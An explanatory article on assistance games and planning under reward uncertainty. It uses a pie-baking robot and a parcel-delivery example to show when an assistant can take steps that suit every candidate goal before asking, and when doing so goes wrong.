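# Taking reward-robust actions first and postponing reward-dependent choices

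## Helping someone whose goal is only partly known

An assistant often has to start work before it fully knows what a person wants. It can first take the steps that are good for every goal the person might have, and leave the other steps until the goal is clear. Researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics study this strategy using the mathematics of planning under uncertainty. They represent the person's goals as numerical rewards and compare plans by the total reward each one earns.

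*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) illustrates the strategy with a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, but she is at the office, where the robot can't reach her to ask. If it picks a filling now, it will probably pick the wrong one. The crust is the same for all three pies, so the robot makes that first, then asks Alice which filling she wants when she comes home and adds it. Rohin Shah retold the example in the TalkRL podcast episode *DeepMind Research Scientist Dr. Rohin Shah on Value Alignment*.

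### The basic terms, with the pie as the example

A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action for how good it is for the person being helped. Suppose Alice gives 12 points to a pie with the filling she wants and none to any other pie, and subtracts 2 points for every hour she has to wait for it after coming home. The crust takes an hour, filling and baking take another hour, Alice will be out all afternoon, and the kitchen has enough flour for only one crust. The robot has three *candidate rewards*, the reward functions it still considers possible, one for each filling. Making the crust is a *reward-robust step* because it is best, or within a stated tolerance of best, under all three candidates. Adding cherries is a *reward-dependent step* because it is good under one candidate and bad under the other two.

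A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a model of step-by-step choice. It consists of states (an empty counter, a crust in the tin, a finished cherry pie), actions (make the crust, wait, add apples), transition probabilities, and rewards. The transition probabilities give the chance that an action leads from one state to another, since a crust may burn, for example. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each situation, such as "wait" when the crust is ready and Alice is still out. The *value* of a policy is the average total reward from following it. A *belief* is the set of probabilities the assistant assigns to the candidate rewards at a given moment. While Alice is at the office, each candidate has probability one third, and once she has asked for cherry, cherry has probability one.

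A policy's *regret* for a given reward is how much less it earns than the best policy for that reward. A robot that knew the filling from the start would have the right pie ready when Alice opened the door and earn all 12 points. The other policies earn less, by different amounts.

| Policy | Value if Alice wants apple | Value if she wants blueberry or cherry | Average value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
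| Bake an apple pie at once | 12 | 0 | 4 | 0 or 12 |
| Wait, ask, then make crust and filling | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Make the crust, wait, ask, fill | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

Making the crust early cuts regret to 2 points, half the regret of asking first. The remaining regret is due to Alice's absence, because no policy averages more than 10 points with one crust and no message from her.

### Learning the reward first, or learning it during the work

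Shah told the TalkRL podcast that a helpful system can be designed in two ways. In *two-phase reward learning*, one module interacts with the person and estimates the reward function that describes what they want, possibly as a probability distribution over several. A second module then acts to maximise expected reward under that estimate, without asking questions as it works. In the other design, assistance, a single planner does both jobs and treats asking a question as an action like any other. Shah said this distinction is separate from how a system is trained, because developers can use human feedback, such as ratings or corrections, to train either kind.

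The formal version of the merged design is the *assistance game*, a model in which person and assistant share one reward function that only the person knows. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters, and a probability distribution that supplies the starting state and one parameter $\theta$. In the pie problem $\Theta$ has three members. At each step $t$ the person H and the assistant R each choose an action, both receive the same reward, and the world moves to its next state. Write $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, which depends on the state, on both actions and on $\theta$. Over $T$ steps a pair of policies, one for the person and one for the assistant, earns on average

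$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\right],$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The person's policy takes the state and $\theta$ as its inputs. The assistant's policy takes the state and the whole history of both players' actions, and never $\theta$ itself.

The pie plan is possible because the robot's policy can depend on the history. Alice's answer is one of her actions, so it enters the history, and the policy can have a separate branch for each answer she might give. The robot can therefore work out the value of "crust, wait, ask, fill" while Alice is still at the office, by averaging over the three possible answers.

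Two-phase reward learning rules out the 10-point plan, which needs work both before and after the question. If the learning phase comes now, the robot can't reach Alice, so its belief stays at one third each. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the best policy after learning has ended is the one that maximises the average of the reward functions under the robot's belief. On that average each filling is worth 4 points, so the robot can do no better than choose one at random. If the learning phase comes when Alice gets home, the robot picks the right filling but scores 8 points because it has spent the afternoon idle.

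An obvious repair is to alternate between learning and acting, for example in blocks of ten steps. Shah and colleagues examined this variant, which they named interactive reward learning, because people often proposed it. Shah concluded that it does not work because the two modules still do not communicate. In the pie example, once the crust is ready, a planner that expects no further information adds a random filling, because that is worth 4 points on average and an empty crust is worth nothing. Stopping there is better only if the planner expects an answer later. A designer could also split the job by hand into a crust task and a filling task, and learn the reward for each separately. That would work here, but only because the designer had already noticed which part of the work all three pies share, and finding that part is the problem to solve.

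Two-phase reward learning is nonetheless a special case of assistance. Shah and colleagues showed that the two are equivalent when the assistance problem is both two-phase and communicative. Both terms have technical definitions, but Shah said they mean roughly that learning comes before acting and that the person's part is to convey information. Under these conditions, nobody does physical work in the first phase, so the only decision to make then is how to learn about the reward. No information arrives in the second phase, so the belief about the reward stays fixed and the best course is to maximise expected reward under it. These two steps are the two modules of reward learning. Assistance can do better only where one of the conditions fails, and the pie plan fails the first because it puts work before the question.

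In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot learns before it acts, but the person's actions earn reward as well as convey information. The person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot watches, and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, and the robot takes $\theta$ to be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If $\theta$ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to the person and one item of each kind is worth 1.00, so a person who considers only the immediate reward makes two staples. A robot that expects such behaviour infers that $\theta$ is below one half and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, and the robot understands that this signals near-indifference, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 of immediate reward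 and gains 4.1 from the robot's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this game to prove that acting as an expert would act alone is not, in general, the best way to teach a robot.

Shah named two more advantages of the merged design. First, a household robot that plans its work while learning the reward function can put off a question until the situation it concerns looks likely to arise. A robot whose only task is to learn the reward function might ask what colour Alice would paint her house, or where she would hide if aliens landed, since both answers bear on her preferences. Second, the robot can learn by watching while it works. It starts with the dirty dishes, which it can wash without knowing Alice's plans, and when it sees her collecting ingredients for a pie, it fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater. With reward learning alone, a robot could get the same information from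 a complete demonstration, but could use it only on the next occasion.

### Where the model came from

Shah said that the general idea was not new in the 2020 paper and credited two earlier lines of work. The older is by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, whose 2007 conference paper, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, described the assistant's problem as a partially observable MDP, an MDP in which the decision-maker cannot see part of the state. Here the hidden part is the person's goal. In the 2014 journal version, they named the model a hidden-goal MDP, and one of their examples of a set of goals was all the dishes a person might want to cook. The person and the assistant take turns, and the assistant sees every action the person takes and may choose to do nothing. They measured regret against an imaginary assistant that knows the goal.

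One of their experiments closely resembles the pie problem. Twelve graduate students cooked in a computer game with eight recipes and six ingredients on two shelves. The assistant could open shelf doors, fetch ingredients, mix, heat and bake, but the researchers barred it from pouring ingredients into the bowl because nobody could undo that step. With one version of the assistant, the students took 1,175 actions, compared with 3,188 for the shortest unaided route, an average saving of 64 per cent. A more hesitant version, which tended to wait until one dish was much the likeliest, saved 54 per cent. With twelve subjects and overlapping error ranges, the gap between the two versions is weak evidence for acting sooner. The evidence for a large saving under both versions is stronger, though the saving depends partly on the researchers' ban on pouring, since the assistant did not work out for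 itself that pouring could wait.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took the second step in 2016 with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In the hidden-goal model, the person is part of the environment, with fixed habits that the assistant learns to predict. In their model, the person is a second player who also looks for the best joint result, and so has a reason to teach, as the paperclip maker does. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, and they saw two faults in using it alone. The first is that a robot that copies a person's reward function may end up wanting coffee itself, when it should want the person to have coffee. The second is that a person teaches poorly by just making coffee efficiently while a silent robot watches.

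They also proved that the two-player game reduces to a partially observable MDP with a single decision-maker. The number of hidden states is the number of world states multiplied by the number of reward parameters. For the pie, that means three copies of the kitchen, one for each filling. Beliefs are so central to this subject because there is always a best pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, so the robot can discard the rest of the history once it has updated its probabilities.

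Laidlaw and colleagues treat the hidden-goal MDP and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as early names for the assistance game. Shah told TalkRL that his contribution was to explain why these models were attractive. The 2020 paper analyzes mathematically whether the best possible agent for an assistance game would behave as people want. It does not address how to build such an agent, and exact solutions are infeasible for large problems of this kind. The pie example therefore shows what a perfect planner would do, but it is not evidence that any existing robot would stop after the crust.

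Few developers adopted the model. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, a researcher who began work on assistance games in 2017 judged that they had been too hard to apply to large models and not very fruitful as theory. By 2022 the standard method was to train a reward model on human preferences and then train a neural network against it, with no person acting alongside the system. Work on assistance games has continued on a smaller scale. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant that helps people build houses in the game Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. They chose this setting partly because its tasks require different amounts of knowledge about the goal, from very little for digging a foundation to a great deal for the final decorations. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues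 at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, presents the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that the same two players repeat many times.

The 2017 project grew out of doubt that people know their own reward functions. People often cannot predict whether they will like durian or coriander until they taste it, and Alice may come home with no idea which pie she wants. Making the crust early still works, since the crust suits whatever she settles on. It depends more heavily on the assumption that the true reward is among the candidates. In the 2016 game, both players start with the same probability distribution over reward functions. Fern and colleagues' assistant has to estimate how likely each goal is, but it is given the set of possible goals.

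## Listing the candidate rewards

Every calculation about the pie so far has assumed a list of three fillings. Someone has to write that list, or give the robot a way to produce it, before the robot can work out which steps the candidates share.

### Four ways to write down what the person might want

The simplest way to represent uncertainty about the reward is a finite list of candidates with a probability for each. If Alice has usually chosen apple, the robot might start with 0.5 for apple, 0.3 for blueberry and 0.2 for cherry. Suppose a delivery of cherries then arrives, and the robot thinks the chance of this was 90 per cent if she wants cherry and 10 per cent otherwise. The probability of cherry rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), about 69 per cent. Much of the theory still uses lists like this. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues assume a set of $N$ possible preferences, and Laidlaw and colleagues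 noted that earlier experiments with assistance games had used about ten candidates or fewer.

A designer who cannot supply probabilities may still be able to supply ranges. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) puts an upper and a lower bound on each reward value and treats every reward function within the bounds as possible. Suppose an apple pie is worth between 8 and 12 points to Alice and a cherry pie between 5 and 10. Either might be the better choice, so the robot asks whether a cherry pie is worth at least 8. If she says no, apple is better whatever the exact values are. If she says yes, the robot can still bake apple and lose at most 2 points. Regan and Boutilier preferred yes-or-no questions because people find it hard to put exact numbers on their preferences. Linear programs can then search the bounds for the plan with the smallest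 worst-case regret.

A third form describes what the assistant may disturb on the way to a known goal. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of the world into those the assistant may change, those it must never change, and those it doesn't know whether it may change. In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet, two others move boxes that may hold something fragile and open a door, and a fourth goes round the boxes but still opens the door. The robot doesn't know whether the user minds any of this. Each way of sorting the unknown features into "may change" and "must not change" is one candidate, so $n$ unknown features give $2^n$ candidates without anyone writing them out. Zhang and colleagues treat every unknown feature as forbidden until the user permits the change. This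 is safe, but it excludes all four routes until the robot has asked.

Sometimes there are too many possible goals to list. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a cooking robot that gets its candidate goals from a language model. For example, when a person asks for a sweet, healthy breakfast and starts fetching oats and fruit, the model generates fruit oatmeal and a fruit parfait as candidates. As the person continues, the model rescores its candidates, drops those that no longer fit and adds new ones.

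Ghose and colleagues compared this robot, which had no list of recipes, with one that had a complete list of 30, over 967 simulated meals averaging about 23 steps. Both robots used the same small language model and could ask questions. The robot without a list took 4.1 unwanted steps per meal, and the robot with the list took 1.6. With a larger model, the robot without a list took 3.1. A correct list therefore helped, but this list was always correct because the simulated person only ever wanted one of the 30 recipes. The comparison doesn't measure how much harm a list does when it lacks the right dish.

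Each form can leave out the true reward. A finite list may omit it, bounds may be too narrow, a designer may mark a feature as free to change when the person wants it left alone, and a language model may never generate the right dish.

### The cost of adding a candidate and the risk of omitting one

Write $A_\theta$ for the set of steps that are good enough under candidate $\theta$. The reward-robust steps for a list $\Theta$ are the ones that all these sets share:

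$$S(\Theta) = \bigcap_{\theta \in \Theta} A_\theta .$$

Adding a candidate $\theta'$ to the list changes the set of robust steps from $S(\Theta)$ to $S(\Theta) \cap A_{\theta'}$, so a longer list can remove robust steps but never add any. With three sweet pies on the list, the robot can grease the tin and make a sugar crust before asking which dish the person wants. Adding a savoury tart rules out the sugar crust, and adding pancakes as well rules out greasing the tin. If the list covered everything a person could conceivably want, the robot could do nothing before asking.

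Now suppose the list holds only the three sweet pies, but Alice wants a savoury tart. As before, the robot earns 12 points for the right dish and loses 2 for each hour she waits, and it has flour for one crust. It could also make a plain crust, which suits the tart but takes 1 point off a sweet pie.

| Plan | Value if Alice wants a sweet pie | Value if she wants the tart |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar crust, wait, ask, fill | 10 | 0 |
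| Plain crust, wait, ask, fill | 9 | 10 |
| Wait, ask, then make crust and filling | 8 | 8 |

Under the rewards on the robot's list, the sugar crust has a regret of 2 points, the smallest of the three. Under Alice's real reward, its regret is 12, because there is no flour left for another crust. Asking her when she comes home reveals the mistake too late. More evidence during the afternoon would not have helped, because the robot updates its belief by multiplying each candidate's probability by how well that candidate fits the evidence, and the tart's probability starts at zero and stays there.

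A modest doubt would have been enough to change the plan. If the robot gives the tart a probability $p$, the sugar crust is worth $10(1-p)$ on average and the plain crust $9(1-p) + 10p = 9 + p$. The plain crust is better when $p$ exceeds $1/11$, about 9 per cent, though it loses 1 point if Alice wants a sweet pie. Adding a strawberry pie to the list would not change the afternoon's work, since it takes the same crust as the others. It matters most to list the candidates that would make an early, irreversible step wrong.

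### When the person wants to do the step herself

Alice might want a cherry pie and also want to make the crust herself, perhaps because she enjoys it. The robot would then be wrong to make the crust, even though every pie on the list needs one and the robot's would be good. The listed rewards depend only on the finished pie, so they leave out her preference about who makes the crust. An assistance game can represent this preference, because its reward may depend on the person's action as well as the assistant's. The designer has to list each filling twice, once with Alice wanting to make the crust and once with her not wanting to, which turns three candidates into six. Making the crust is then reward-dependent, while clearing the counter and setting out the flour are probably still robust.

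Several studies suggest that such preferences are common enough to list. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) appeared to judge separately how much work an AI system should do, how closely people should stay involved and who should decide. Those who worried that automation would reduce their personal fulfilment wanted less of it. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, people generally wanted more control in riskier situations and ranked the fully autonomous robot last for high-risk tasks. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and Tuyls (2025) trained a language-model assistant to increase the person's ability to bring about changes, so that it would step aside at important decisions. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time, although it made 38 per cent fewer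 suggestions. The sample is small, but the result suggests that an assistant may not always help more by doing more.

### Wrong models of the person

Even with a complete list of candidate rewards, a robot can draw the wrong conclusion if it misreads the person's behaviour. For example, it may be wrong about whether the person is trying to teach it. A *literal* person pursues the goal, while a *pedagogic* person chooses actions that will show the robot what the goal is. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates the difference with a robot that does not know whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass. Suppose the robot starts at even odds and sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it raises the probability that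 grass is forbidden to two thirds. If it assumes the person is teaching, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden, and it may be wrong if the person was being literal.

Milli and Dragan proved that the second kind of mismatch is never the better one. Write $u_{PL}$ for the payoff that the two share when the person is pedagogic and the robot expects a literal one, and name the other three pairings in the same way, with the person's letter first. Then

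$$u_{PP} \ge u_{PL} \ge u_{LL} \ge u_{LP}.$$

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to the person it expects. The middle one holds because a person who teaches the literal robot does at least as well as one who doesn't. So, whatever the task, a literal robot with a teaching person does at least as well as a teaching-minded robot with a literal person.

Milli and Dragan also tested the claim on data from 60 people who moved through a grid with three colours of tile, each either safe or penalised, which gives eight candidate rewards. Some participants played only for their own points, while others knew that a learner would see their moves and earned a bonus for the learner's score. As the proof predicts, the robot that expected teaching did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly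 better even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. Part of the reason is that the teaching model described only 70 per cent of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. In simulation, however, this mixture lowered the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching only to 90 per cent, still above the literal robot's, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify.

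Literal reading has a cost too. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a game in which it leaves the person unable to correct the robot. Two blocks are stacked, and the person and then the robot will each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Someone who wants A must play at the side, while someone who wants B could start with either move. If the literal robot's belief in A was $b$, a side move raises it to

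$$\frac{b}{b + \frac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b},$$

which is below one half whenever $b$ is below one third. The robot then puts its block on top and completes B. If the person plays on top instead, the robot plays at the side and the result is B again. A robot that expects teaching takes a side move to mean A and a top move to mean B, so the person can get either shape.

Lazarski and Fisac's proof covers games in which the person loses nothing by signalling, and they checked it by computation, without human participants. The trap also depends on the person being able to communicate only by placing a block, whereas Alice can say "no". Based on the human data, literal reading is the safer default, as long as the robot does not start with a lopsided belief and the person can correct it in words.

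A written instruction also needs interpretation. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer wrote as evidence about the one the designer meant. In its example, the designer scores routes over grass and dirt and never thinks of lava. The training map has no lava, so any penalty for it would have led to the same behaviour there, and the robot keeps all those penalties as candidates. The list therefore grows where the designer's instruction was never tested. When lava appears, the robot plans for the worst candidate and goes round the lava. Planning this way also keeps the robot away from good things the designer forgot to mention, such as a pot of gold. The method still needs a starting set of rewards that includes the true one or something close to it.

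A robot can also infer the wrong reward because it is mistaken about the person's options. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she hasn't noticed the cheap ones. A robot that thinks she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packets. In their simulations, the true reward was always among the candidates. Median regret was zero for every type of error about the options, so many mistakes did no harm. The worst losses came when the person's actual options only partly overlapped with those the robot assumed, and the best option was one the robot wrongly thought the person had. Those losses could be ten times as large as the worst losses under neighbouring types of error.

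### Signs that the list is wrong

An objection to a step that every candidate recommends is a strong warning that the list may be missing the true reward, but an ordinary belief update doesn't register it. Suppose the robot thinks Alice would object to a sugar crust with probability 0.01, whichever of three sweet pies she wants. If she phones to object, the three candidates stay at one third each, because the objection was equally unlikely under all of them. The update discards the useful fact that it was unlikely under every candidate.

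One remedy is to put "none of these" on the list. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.05 and Alice would object half the time if it were true. Her objection then raises its probability to 0.025/(0.025 + 0.0095), about 72 per cent, and the robot should stop and ask an open question. Similarly, the system in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) always keeps a default goal on its list and falls back on it when no other candidate is likely.

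Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, measured how well the candidates explain a person's input. Their robot assumes a person gives the input $u$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta C_\theta(u)}$, where $C_\theta(u)$ is the cost of that input under candidate $\theta$. A large $\beta$ means the candidate explains the person's behaviour well, and a $\beta$ near zero means the behaviour looks random. The robot estimates $\beta$ along with $\theta$, and if $\beta$ is low for every candidate, it learns little from the input. Twelve people then corrected a robot arm carrying a cup. When they corrected something outside the robot's list, such as the angle of the cup, this method had significantly lower regret than one with a fixed $\beta$. When the list did cover the correction,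 the two methods did equally well. The improvement came from not learning the wrong thing from corrections outside the list, since the robot still had no way to learn what the person wanted.

The check can also fail to detect that the list is wrong. Some people who steered the cup away from their own bodies happened to steer it away from a laptop too, and the robot became confident that they cared about the laptop. Bobu and colleagues warn that this problem gets worse as the list grows, because a long list will usually contain a candidate that fits. Low confidence may also come from a wrong model of the person rather than a wrong list.

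Other signs need less calculation. If Alice answers "leek" to a question about fillings, no candidate fits, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot return to a safe default when it sees a choice it had thought impossible. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations, infers that the person has not yet shown what they want for those features, and asks for a demonstration that fills the gap. The follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), uses the same signal to choose questions, but it assumes that the robot already has a set of candidate features and does not add any that are missing.

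A user's silence is weak evidence that the list is right. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) includes a type of user who tells the agent nothing false but doesn't correct its wrong assumptions. This exploits the tendency of language-model agents to settle on their first plausible interpretation. Alice may watch the robot roll out a sugar crust and say nothing because she is busy or thinks it plans to make a second crust.

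## Testing whether a step can be taken before the reward is known

Once a robot has a list of candidate rewards, it can check each possible next step against all of them. Write $Q^*_\theta(s,a)$ for the total reward the assistant would earn by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards, if $\theta$ were the true reward and the assistant knew it. Write $V^*_\theta(s)$ for the highest of these values over all the actions. The difference

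$$L_\theta(s,a) = V^*_\theta(s) - Q^*_\theta(s,a)$$

is the loss from taking $a$ now instead of the best action for $\theta$. An action is a reward-robust step in state $s$ if this loss is zero under every candidate. The tolerant version of the test allows a loss of up to $\varepsilon$ under every candidate, where $\varepsilon$ is a shortfall the designer is willing to accept. The set $A_\theta$ introduced earlier then consists of the actions with $L_\theta(s,a) \le \varepsilon$.

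For Alice's pie, the values depend on how long the robot has before she comes home.

| Situation | Step | Value if she wants apple | Value if she wants blueberry or cherry | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours left, no crust | Make the crust | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Two hours left, no crust | Wait an hour | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| One hour left, crust ready | Add apple | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| One hour left, crust ready | Wait an hour | 10 | 10 | 2 |

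With two hours left, making the crust passes the strict test. Once the crust is ready, no action passes it, but waiting passes with a tolerance of 2. With three hours left, making the crust and waiting are both worth 12 under every candidate, so both pass. If the crust might take more than an hour, starting early is better. The test covers only actions the robot can take in its current state, so it does not identify shared steps that come late in the plan, such as brushing the lid with egg.

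The robot has to check all the candidates together, because every two of them can share a step even when no step suits them all. Suppose an apple pie works with a butter or shortbread crust, a blueberry pie with shortbread or oat, and a cherry pie with oat or butter. Any two of the pies share a crust, but no crust suits all three. Javdani's *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy* (2017) addresses the same problem in robots that gather information before acting. A robot that has to press a microwave button does not need to know exactly where the microwave is, because one push works for a range of positions. Javdani called the set of possibilities under which a decision succeeds its decision region. The robot can stop gathering information when all the remaining possibilities lie inside one region. If the regions do not overlap, it is enough to rule out at least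 one possibility from every pair that belongs to different regions. If they do overlap, as they do for the crusts, Javdani's method has to compare larger groups. Once Alice has ruled out cherry, the remaining pies both work with shortbread, so the robot can make that crust without knowing which pie she wants.

The test involves solving one planning problem per candidate, each with a known reward. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) explains that each pass of the standard algorithm takes time proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Testing three candidates therefore takes three times as long as testing one. The Minecraft assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues has $10^{400}$ possible houses, too many to test them all, but a designer could test a random sample. If a step is bad under candidates whose total probability is $q$, then $m$ independent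 draws miss all of them with probability $(1-q)^m$. For $q$ of 5 per cent, 59 draws bring that chance below 5 per cent. Sampling is likely to miss a rare candidate that would make a step disastrous, so the designer should add such candidates by hand.

### The guarantee and its proof

Suppose the assistant takes only reward-robust steps until it learns the true reward, then follows the best policy for that reward. If it learns the reward without losing any reward in the process, and does so before the first choice on which the candidates disagree (the first state in which no action passes the strict test), it earns as much as an assistant that knew the reward from the start.

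To prove this, count steps from 0 and let $\tau$ be the step at which the assistant learns $\theta$. At every earlier step $t$ its action has zero loss, so

$$V^*_\theta(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma V^*_\theta(s_{t+1})\right].$$

Replacing $V^*_\theta(s_{t+1})$ by the same expression one step later, and continuing until step $\tau$, gives

$$V^*_\theta(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t<\tau} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^\tau V^*_\theta(s_\tau)\right].$$

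The sum is what the assistant earns before it learns the reward. The last term is what it earns afterwards, because it follows the best policy for $\theta$ from step $\tau$ on. Its total is therefore $V^*_\theta(s_0)$, the most any policy can earn. This holds for every $\theta$ on the list, so the assistant doesn't need probabilities for the candidates.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, analysed an assistance game in which the person reveals the whole reward function at a random time. They proved that once the assistant knows the reward, it can do no better than follow an optimal policy for it, which is the fact the last step relies on.

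With a tolerance, the losses add up. If $V^\pi_\theta(s_0)$ is what the assistant's policy $\pi$ earns on average, then

$$V^*_\theta(s_0) - V^\pi_\theta(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t<\tau} \gamma^t L_\theta(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

which is at most $n\varepsilon$ if the assistant takes $n$ steps before it learns the reward. In the pie problem, making the crust loses nothing and waiting for Alice loses 2, which gives the regret of 2 points calculated at the start. A designer who can accept a total loss of 10 points over 40 steps should therefore set $\varepsilon$ at a quarter of a point. Mercier and Van Hentenryck (2007), in *Performance Analysis of Online Anticipatory Algorithms for Large Multistage Stochastic Integer Programs*, proved the matching result for planners that are uncertain about future events, such as which customers will call. They compared such a planner with a clairvoyant one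 and showed that its expected shortfall is the sum of the expected losses of its separate decisions.

The answer has to arrive in time on the path the assistant takes. In the model of Turner and colleagues, the assistant's actions do not affect when the answer arrives, but in practice they may. A robot fetching flour from a cellar with no phone signal could miss Alice's call. Turner and colleagues mention a similar risk, that people may be unable to reach and correct an assistant that has gone too far away.

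### When the answer does not arrive in time

Suppose the robot has a parcel for Alice, who is equally likely to want it at her office or at her house. Step $a$ is to drive out of town to a fork, where one road leads to the office and the other to the house. The parcel is worth 10 points in the right place and 0 in the wrong one, and the robot has no time to turn back. Step $b$ is to leave the parcel at a nearby shop, which is worth 9 points wherever she wants it.

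Under either candidate, $a$ is worth 10 and $b$ is worth 9, so only $a$ passes the strict test. But if no answer comes, the robot has to guess at the fork and earns 5 on average, less than the 9 it would have earned from $b$. If the robot can phone Alice from the fork but loses $c$ points by doing so, $a$ is worth $10-c$ and is the right choice only if $c$ is below 1. Once at the fork, the robot should be willing to lose up to 5 points to get the answer, since guessing is worth only 5. If the answer is free but arrives with probability $w$, $a$ is worth $10w + 5(1-w)$, which exceeds 9 only when $w$ is above 0.8.

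Step $a$ loses 5 on average, all of it at the fork, while step $b$ loses 1, all of it immediately. Applying the test only to the first choice went wrong because it left out the loss at the fork.

The two values of 10 for step $a$ come from different continuations, the office road under one candidate and the house road under the other, and a robot that doesn't know the reward cannot follow both. Treating both values as achievable is an error that researchers on games with hidden information call *strategy fusion*. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave, 2024) illustrates it with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player makes a hidden choice or leaves the game for a payoff of $-0.6$. If a planner solves the game separately for each hidden choice, the second player always answers rock with paper, paper with scissors and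 scissors with rock. Playing then appears to be worth $-1$, so the planner leaves. But the second player cannot see the choice, and playing is actually worth 0 on average.

Arjonilla and colleagues address this error by postponing the assumption of full knowledge. For the first several moves, their planner uses one strategy for all the cases a player cannot tell apart, and it assumes full knowledge only after that. They proved that in a finite game a long enough look-ahead removes the error, though a longer look-ahead also needs more samples. For the parcel, a look-ahead of two moves is enough, because the planner then has to choose one road for both candidates and computes that $a$ is worth 5.

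The loss can be far larger than 4 points. In an example from Mercier and Van Hentenryck, a planner can stop and get nothing, or continue and guess the result of a coin toss before it happens. Suppose a correct guess gains 1 and a wrong guess loses 1,000. A planner that solves heads and tails separately finds a gain of 1 in each case, so it always continues and averages $-499.5$.

Mercier and Van Hentenryck also give a way to detect the danger in advance. They define the *anticipatory gap* of a state as the smallest average loss of any decision there. It equals the average of the best values under each candidate minus the best average value of a single action. In the parcel problem, the gap is 0 at the start and $10 - 5 = 5$ at the fork. Because 5 is more than the 1 point that $b$ gives up, the robot should take $a$ only if it expects an answer on the way. When the gaps are small all along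 the plan, the planner can safely choose by these values, because its expected total loss is at most the largest sum of gaps along any path plus a sampling error. That error shrinks exponentially as the planner draws more scenarios.

Planners that assume all uncertainty will disappear after the next step run the same risk, and they also assign no value to asking a question, as *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) points out.

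The parcel example does not contradict the *sure-thing principle*, which Leonard Savage introduced in 1954 and whose history Pearl (2016) traces. In Savage's story, a businessman would buy a property if he knew that one party was going to win the election, and would also buy it if he knew that the other was, so he should buy it without knowing. The robot would likewise take $a$ if it knew that Alice wanted the office, and also if it knew that she wanted the house. But $a$ is only the beginning of a plan, and no complete plan is best under both candidate rewards: the office road earns 10 or 0, the house road 0 or 10, and the shop 9 either way. Colin Blyth likewise concluded that the principle does not apply to alternatives that involve sequential operations.

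### Good under every candidate and good on average

If the answer will come in time, a reward-robust step is also the best on average, whatever probabilities the robot gives the candidates. However, a step that is best on average may not be reward-robust. For example, suppose the robot can put ground almonds in the crust. Under nine of ten equally likely candidates, this makes the pie worth 3 points more. Under the tenth, Alice has stopped eating nuts, and the pie loses all 10 points it would have earned. The average gain is $0.9 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 10 = 1.7$, so a robot that maximises the average adds the almonds. But adding them fails the strict test, because it makes the pie worse under one candidate. The robot could instead leave them out of the crust and offer them as a topping when Alice comes home.

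A step can be best on average without being best under any single candidate. Leaving the parcel at the shop is one such step if no answer will come.

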